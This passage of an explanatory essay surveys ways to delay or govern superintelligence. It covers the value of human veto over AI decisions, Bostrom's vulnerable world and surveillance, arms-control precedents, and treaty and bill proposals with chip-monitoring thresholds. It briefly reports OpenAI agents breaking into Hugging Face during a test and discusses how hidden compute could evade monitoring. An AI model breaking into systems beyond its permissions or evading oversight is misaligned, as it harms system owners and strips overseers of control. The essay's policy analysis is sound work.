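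Forethought's *AI for AI for Epistemics* predicts that anyone willing to spend enough computing power will soon be able to build strong reasoning tools quickly. That would make it easier for each side to have its own tools, or for independent groups to compare several. It would also help propagandists. Forethought warns that coordination tools could help a small group seize power, and that tools for making binding commitments could be used for extortion. *AI Epistemic Risks* (Yang, Casper and colleagues, 2026) describes AI as a danger to humanity's collective ability to form accurate beliefs. Costello, Pennycook and Rand, who showed how well AI can correct false beliefs, are among its 30 authors.

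Forethought thinks the results could be self-reinforcing, because good tools can help people recognize better ones, while people with corrupt tools may not be able to tell that anything is wrong. If so, the first widely used tools matter a great deal. But the companies best placed to supply them are already racing to build superintelligence, so governments would be taking advice from these companies on whether to stop them.

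### When the human check stops helping

Chess players tried Vinge's suggestion. In a 2005 tournament open to any combination of people and machines, two American amateurs with three ordinary computers beat grandmasters who also had computers. Chess programs have since become so strong that a human partner adds little or nothing.

The same thing can happen wherever the machine keeps improving. Suppose an AI answers yes-or-no questions correctly with probability *a*. A person checks each answer, catches a share *c* of its mistakes and wrongly overrules a share *w* of its correct answers. The pair is then right with probability

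*a* × (1 − *w*) + (1 − *a*) × *c*,

which is higher than *a* only while *a* is less than *c*/(*c* + *w*). If the person catches 60% of the mistakes and wrongly overrules 5% of the correct answers, the limit is about 92%. With an AI that is right 80% of the time, the pair is right 88% of the time. With one that is right 95% of the time, the pair is right only about 93% of the time, so anyone who cared about average accuracy would remove the person.

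Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone combined the results of 106 experiments in 2024 and found that people working with AI did worse on average than the better of the two working alone. Working together tended to help where people were better than the AI and to hurt where the AI was better. *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (2026) reports that in a contest to predict which crowdfunding projects would raise the most money, teams of people and AI did no better than the best AI model alone.

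Decisions about irreversible acts should aim to prevent mistaken action rather than maximize average accuracy. If a government launches missiles only when both an AI and an officer approve, the officer can make a mistaken launch less likely even if his judgment is usually worse than the AI's. Suppose the AI wrongly recommends a launch in one crisis in a thousand. An officer who would reject nine in ten of those recommendations reduces the risk of a mistaken launch to one in ten thousand, but an officer who has learned to approve whatever the AI recommends does not reduce it at all.

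People can still usefully veto an AI's decisions after their advice has stopped improving them, provided they stay willing to use the veto. But a veto takes time, and a government that fears a sudden attack may decide that waiting is too dangerous. Once it lets the AI decide, its safety depends on whether the AI's goals match people's goals. The tools were supposed to give people more time to solve that problem.

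## Laws, treaties and surveillance for people as they are

Governments can also gain time by keeping the most dangerous capabilities out of everyone's hands, including their own. This would not require people to become smarter or less selfish, or anyone to build a superhuman machine. Anyone who thinks only such a machine or better people can save humanity has to explain why laws, inspectors and police could not.

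### The vulnerable world hypothesis

In his 2019 paper on the subject, Bostrom imagines that nuclear bombs had turned out to be easy to make. Leo Szilard, the physicist who thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, might have realized that anyone could set one off by passing a current through a piece of metal between two sheets of glass. He could hardly have persuaded other physicists to keep quiet without telling them why, and sooner or later a student would have worked it out. Governments could have closed physics departments or confiscated the world's glass, but Bostrom expects that extortionists, nihilists and people who just wanted to see what would happen would still have destroyed many cities. It was luck that real bombs need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are hard to produce.

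Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls so far have been white, meaning beneficial, and some have been grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it, and people could not uninvent it. His vulnerable world hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless the world leaves the "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states cannot reliably stop individuals from breaking the law, and nobody can reliably make states cooperate when their security is at stake. People also have a wide range of motives, and a few people, the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy the world if they could. Bostrom considers the hypothesis an open question, but thinks it unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

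He divides the possible vulnerabilities into four types.

| Type and example | Danger | What could help |
|---|---|---|
| Type 1, "easy nukes" | A few individuals use a cheap and terrible weapon | Very effective policing in every country |
| Type 2a, "safe first strike" | Powerful states gain by attacking or by taking huge risks | Strong global governance |
| Type 2b, "worse global warming" | Very many people each do a little damage for profit | Global governance and ordinary law enforcement |
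| Type 0, "surprising strangelets" | An invention has a hidden danger that even careful people miss | More caution, if everyone exercises it |

The last example is a physics experiment that unexpectedly converts the Earth into an exotic form of matter. Bostrom thinks a race to superintelligence could be type 2a, because the leading developer might have to choose between launching an unsafe machine and losing the lead to someone more reckless.

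He considers four remedies. Restricting technology works only if it is selective. Ending all invention would do so much harm that he would count it as an existential catastrophe, although he would discourage a few lines of research, such as using lasers to enrich uranium. He has little faith in changing people's motives. If one person could devastate civilization, reformers would have to leave no one willing to do it. To make everyone else more altruistic, they would have to compete with advertisers, religions and political movements that already want to shape people's values. He accepts that better motives could supplement other measures, but of the four remedies, he thinks only preventive policing and global governance could protect against most vulnerabilities.

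### Watching everyone

Bostrom illustrates preventive policing with a "High-tech Panopticon". Everyone wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones that send encrypted recordings to a computer. AI programs look for suspicious movements and objects and alert a human officer, who can ask the wearer for an explanation or send a drone or the police. Bostrom calculates that this would cost about $140 per person each year, or less than 1% of world output.

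Even a very accurate system would make many mistakes. Suppose one person in a million is plotting mass murder, which is 8,000 people worldwide. If the system caught 99.9% of them and wrongly accused one innocent person in ten thousand, it would miss eight plotters and accuse 800,000 innocent people, or about a hundred for each plotter. Bostrom thinks the public might accept jailing that many innocent people for each plotter after terrorists had destroyed a few cities. Civilization could survive the eight missed plotters if each destroyed one city, but not if each released a plague that killed billions.

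The same equipment could help a dictator crush any rebellion before it began. A world government with such powers might also last indefinitely, because it could prevent anyone from trying a different system and showing that it worked better. If surveillance cut the yearly risk of individual attackers causing an existential catastrophe from 1% to 0.1%, but added a 1% yearly risk of permanent tyranny, the total yearly risk would rise to about 1.1%.

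One possible compromise is to build the system and leave it switched off until a black ball appears. Bostrom calls this "turnkey totalitarianism" and admits it is risky even if nobody intends to switch it on. He suggests designing it to work only with permission from several independent bodies. But he doubts that governments could wait until the danger was obvious to build it, because they might then have only hours or days.

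A commenter on *Enlightenment values in a vulnerable world* complains that critics often misread Bostrom as claiming that mass surveillance is necessary in general. Bostrom claims this only for certain dangerous technologies, which he calls black balls, such as a germ that would let a single attacker kill billions. He does not say whether the benefits of surveillance would outweigh its dangers overall. He also recommends less drastic measures, such as having a few closely monitored companies make DNA to order instead of letting anyone buy a machine that makes it.

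### Nuclear weapons and false alarms

In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s, but only nine have them now. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which took effect in 1970, nearly every other country has promised not to acquire them and lets international inspectors check its nuclear facilities. South Africa built six bombs and then dismantled them.

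The treaty is only one reason for this success. Enriching uranium takes large, expensive plants that are hard to hide, and some countries did without bombs because the United States promised to defend them. Enforcement has also been uneven. Israel, India and Pakistan never joined, and North Korea withdrew in 2003 and tested a bomb three years later. In June 2025, Israel and the United States bombed nuclear sites in Iran, which was still a member.

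Limiting the number of nuclear powers did not make the existing ones safe. On 26 September 1983, a Soviet satellite system signalled that the United States had launched a missile, and then four more. Relations were already very bad, as Soviet forces had shot down a South Korean airliner earlier that month. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, told his superiors the alarm was false, partly because he expected a real attack to involve far more than five missiles. He later admitted that he had not been sure. Sunlight reflected from clouds had set off the alarm.

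Petrov could not have launched anything himself, and his superiors might have reached the same conclusion without him. The Cuban missile crisis of 1962 may have come closer to war. American ships were dropping small explosive charges to force a Soviet submarine to the surface, and its captain reportedly wanted to fire a nuclear torpedo at them until another officer, Vasily Arkhipov, talked him out of it. Kennedy later estimated that the crisis had between a one in three and a one in two chance of leading to nuclear war.

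Bostrom cites a 2013 estimate that the superpowers had a less than even chance of avoiding nuclear war, but notes that Kenneth Waltz and John Mueller, two prominent scholars of international security, thought the danger was always very low. The near misses can't show who is right, because survivors would remember the same false alarms whether the risk from each was high or low. If ten false alarms each had a one-in-twenty chance of starting a war, the chance of avoiding war was about 60%, compared with about 99% if each had a one-in-a-thousand chance.

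Governments have also let some protections lapse. New START, the last treaty limiting the American and Russian nuclear arsenals, expired in February 2026 without a replacement.

### A ban without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1975, bans germ weapons completely but provides for no routine inspections. The Soviet Union helped negotiate and signed it in 1972. Soviet leaders then secretly expanded their biological weapons programme and hid much of it inside a supposedly civilian organization called Biopreparat. Tens of thousands of people eventually worked on the programme.

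In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Officials blamed contaminated meat. Western governments suspected the truth, but they learned how large the Soviet biological weapons programme was only after Vladimir Pasechnik, a senior Biopreparat scientist, defected in 1989. Boris Yeltsin, the Russian president, admitted in 1992 that the programme existed.

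A ban without inspections may even help a cheat, because a weapon is more useful when rivals have given it up. The United States had ended its own programme in 1969, but in 2001 it rejected a plan to add inspections to the convention, arguing that they would not catch cheats and might expose companies' secrets. The first objection is reasonable, because a vaccine laboratory can look much like a weapons laboratory.

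Luck limited the damage at Sverdlovsk. The wind carried most of the spores away from the centre of the city, and anthrax rarely spreads between people. The Soviet programme also produced smallpox, which spreads from person to person.

### Ozone and embryos

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 is the best example of successful restraint. Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), used in refrigerators and spray cans, were destroying the ozone layer, which protects life from ultraviolet light. Every country in the United Nations eventually joined, and together they eliminated about 99% of production of the chemicals it covers. Members restricted trade with countries that stayed out, and richer members paid poorer ones to switch to substitutes.

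Cheating could be detected in the atmosphere without inspecting every factory. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one banned CFC had been rising for several years, and others later traced much of the increase to eastern China. Emissions fell again after the Chinese government acted. Most manufacturers could also make money from the substitutes.

Luck mattered here too. Paul Crutzen, who shared a Nobel Prize for research on ozone, pointed out that industry might have chosen compounds containing bromine instead of chlorine. Bromine compounds destroy ozone much faster, and he thought they could have opened a catastrophic hole over the whole world in the 1970s, before scientists understood the chemistry.

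Restraint on editing human embryos has mostly held, apart from the Chinese biophysicist He Jiankui's experiment. A journalist exposed it in November 2018, after the edited twins had been born, so his legal punishment came too late to protect them. In 2019 the Russian biologist Denis Rebrikov announced plans to edit embryos for pregnancy, but did not carry them out after scientists and health officials objected. Governments find this restraint fairly easy because most couples who want to avoid passing on a disease can have their embryos tested instead, and because an edited baby gives a government no quick advantage over a rival. Governments could gain much more from superintelligence.

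### Calls to prohibit superintelligence

On 22 October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it will be safe and controllable and the public strongly supports it. Bloomberg Law's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) lists the prince, the AI pioneer Hinton and the political strategist Steve Bannon among the signatories.

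The computer scientist Stuart Russell, who also signed, described the statement as a demand for adequate safety measures and not a ban in the usual sense, according to Hardin (2026), in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*. But it would work as a ban until someone could meet the conditions. In a poll that the institute released with the statement, 64% of Americans thought that nobody should develop superintelligence before scientists agree that it is safe, and only 5% supported unregulated development. The institute's president, Max Tegmark, concluded that 95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence. That goes beyond the poll's results, because someone can want regulation without wanting to stop.

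A month later the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky helped to found when he still wanted superintelligence as soon as possible, published a draft treaty. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition, led by the United States and China, that would limit the number of arithmetical operations developers may use to train an AI. They could use up to 10^22 freely and would need approval and monitoring between 10^22 and 10^24. Anything larger would be illegal. Training the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10^24, so some companies have already exceeded the limit, but people could continue to use existing models.

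The treaty relies on monitoring chips, because they are much easier to find than software. Nvidia designs most AI chips and the Taiwanese company TSMC makes them, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML produces. Owners would have to move any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, to a monitored facility. If each chip did a thousand trillion useful operations a second, a hidden cluster of 16 would need about two years to do 10^24 operations.

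That protection would disappear quickly if research continued. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better methods cut the operations needed for a given level of ability by two-thirds every year. At that rate, a single H100 could do the work of 16 after about two and a half years, and after a little over four years developers could match a training run of 10^24 operations without reaching the level that requires monitoring. The treaty would therefore also ban some research. Scher and colleagues dislike this, but argue that it would affect only the thousands or tens of thousands of people with the necessary skills.

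MIRI's *Summary* (2026) lists precedents for many of the treaty's provisions. Inspectors already use cameras at nuclear facilities, and the Chemical Weapons Convention allows governments to demand inspections at short notice. But no government demanded one in that convention's first 25 years. Some of the other precedents have ended, including the 1987 treaty on medium-range missiles, which the United States left in 2019 after accusing Russia of cheating.

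*Keep the Future Human*, by the physicist Aguirre (2025), proposes starting with national laws. These would cap the computing power that companies may use to train and run AI, and make companies liable for harm from the most dangerous systems even if they had not been careless. Aguirre thinks the danger comes from combining three properties in one machine: the ability to act independently, broad ability and high intelligence. He would allow AI that is outstanding at one task, or broadly capable but under close human control. The agents that companies already sell combine all three properties to some degree, so regulators would have to decide where to set the limit.

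### What governments have proposed

On 30 November 2026 the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called for nations to agree that humans must always control AI. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) sets out four principles for a "Manchester Compact", which Britain hopes the G20 group of major economies will agree in 2027:

- people can tell when AI is going wrong and step in;
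- developers are open about risks and report incidents quickly;
- independent experts can check how developers manage the risks;
- AI serves purposes such as science and medicine and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

Britain's AI Security Institute told Burnham that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that nobody has reliable proof they will work on more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). If so, no developer can yet promise that the first principle will hold for a superintelligence. Taken literally, the principle would rule out building one for now, but the announcement sets no limit on computing power and describes no penalties.

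American legislators have made more specific proposals. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three in Congress, none of which is law. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and let the government limit how fast AI's abilities grow, though most of its measures would take 18 months to start. The revised FRONTIER Act has no binding federal safety standards. An earlier version, introduced in July, was meant to replace differing state rules with national ones (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026), but none of the three proposals would now override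 stronger state laws.

Rules that govern a model's release come too late for some dangers. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July did so during a test, and a company can use a powerful unreleased model to build the next one. For this reason, Scher and colleagues want governments to intervene before training. The SAFE AI Act comes closest to doing so.

Companies also try to shape the rules. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, describes a leaked draft bill that Anthropic had circulated to legislators. He thinks the bill is much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and might even make it harder to stop the release of a dangerous model.

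### Secret projects, rival states and lost benefits

Verification is the most serious technical difficulty. Scher acknowledged in *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* (2025), a talk on the treaty, that inspectors would struggle to tell harmless AI work from dangerous work. Under MIRI's plan, they would also have to find chips that companies and governments already own. A data centre is easier to find than a germ laboratory, but the research ban would pose much the same problem as the Biological Weapons Convention, because a few people with good ideas could do the banned research without a special building.

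The longer a secret project takes, the more likely it is to be caught. If intelligence agencies had a 30% chance of discovering it each year, they would catch a five-year project about 83% of the time but a one-year project only 30% of the time. Scher and colleagues concede that a country with plenty of chips might be able to break the treaty quickly. Dismantling the chips and the factories that make them could lengthen a secret project to ten years and raise the chance of detection to 97%, but Scher and colleagues thought governments would be less likely to accept this.

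Rivalry weakens a partial agreement. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if the United States stopped alone, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries stopped but didn't restrain others, someone else would probably catch up within a couple of years. Their treaty therefore permits sanctions against anyone who tries to build a superintelligence and, as a last resort, cyberattacks or military strikes. These measures might work against a small country, but an attack on a data centre in a nuclear-armed one could start the kind of war the treaty is supposed to help prevent. The governing council must also decide unanimously, so the United States or China could block action against itself.

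The treaty would also have to last. If it had a 2% chance of collapsing each year, it would have about a 60% chance of surviving the 25 years that enhanced researchers would need to grow up, and a 36% chance of lasting 50 years. A government could leave legally by giving a year's notice.

Some critics fear that the treaty would encourage tyranny, because officials would track researchers and control much of the world's computing power. Scher and colleagues reply that without a treaty, perhaps one to ten people would control the first obedient superintelligence, and that this would be far more dangerous to freedom. That is a good reply if someone is likely to build one soon without a treaty. A chip inspector also intrudes much less on most people's lives than a freedom tag.

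A long halt would also give up benefits, including treatments for ageing that a superintelligence might have found in time to help people alive today. Aguirre thinks that AI tools under human control could still transform medicine, science and education, and MIRI's treaty would permit specialized AI for diagnosing disease and making discoveries. Nobody knows how much would be lost, because some discoveries may depend on the broad abilities that both proposals would limit. People could not undo a fatal mistake, but they could end a halt if they learned to build a superintelligence safely.

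### What kind of society could live with such powers

Nielsen thinks people worry too much about whether a superintelligence would obey and too little about the power it would give its users. A perfectly obedient machine would still be disastrous if it obeyed a cult like Aum Shinrikyo. Solving alignment would therefore not remove the need for laws about who may use such a machine and for what.

He also argues that whether a discovery is a "recipe for ruin" depends partly on the society that makes it. A germ that would devastate one population might not harm an immune one, and long-range missiles are less dangerous if a working shield already exists. A society could therefore live with much dangerous knowledge if it prepared its defences early enough. But some recipes might defeat every defence, and then the only protection would be to suppress the research that leads to them. Officials would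 find this hard to justify in public, because a convincing explanation of the danger might teach someone how to cause it. Szilard has the same problem in Bostrom's story.

In his 2022 book *Planet in Peril*, the historian Michael Bess wants countries to prevent self-destruction by gradually strengthening the United Nations over the coming century, drawing on the experience of the European Union and NATO. Gradual change gives governments time to build trust before they give up much power, which makes a world tyranny less likely. But a plan that takes until 2100 would come much too late if companies build a superintelligence within a few years, so it would need something like MIRI's treaty in the meantime.

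Bostrom notes that, in theory, one dominant superpower could also impose order in an emergency. The United States came close to having that power between 1945 and 1949, when it alone had nuclear weapons. The philosopher Bertrand Russell wanted it to threaten the Soviet Union with war unless the Soviets accepted international control of atomic energy. President Truman made no such threat, but another leader might have. A superintelligence could give its owner a much larger advantage than the nuclear monopoly did.

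Laws can make people safer without making them better. The Montreal Protocol protected the ozone layer even though most people who bought a new refrigerator never thought about it. But someone has to write the rules, vote for them and refuse to make exceptions for a friend or a rich company. An inspection system needs honest inspectors, and a warning system needs officers like Petrov. There are far fewer people in these roles than a programme of moral reform would have to reach, and institutions can select them, train them and make them check each other's work.

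Scher and colleagues believe that governments would agree to stop if leaders understood how dangerous superintelligence is. On this view, leaders need better information more than better character. The Cold War is a reason to doubt this. Both superpowers knew that their weapons could destroy them, and Bostrom points out that scrapping most of those weapons could have reduced the danger and saved more than ten trillion dollars. But the two countries kept tens of thousands of them for decades because neither trusted the other to disarm.
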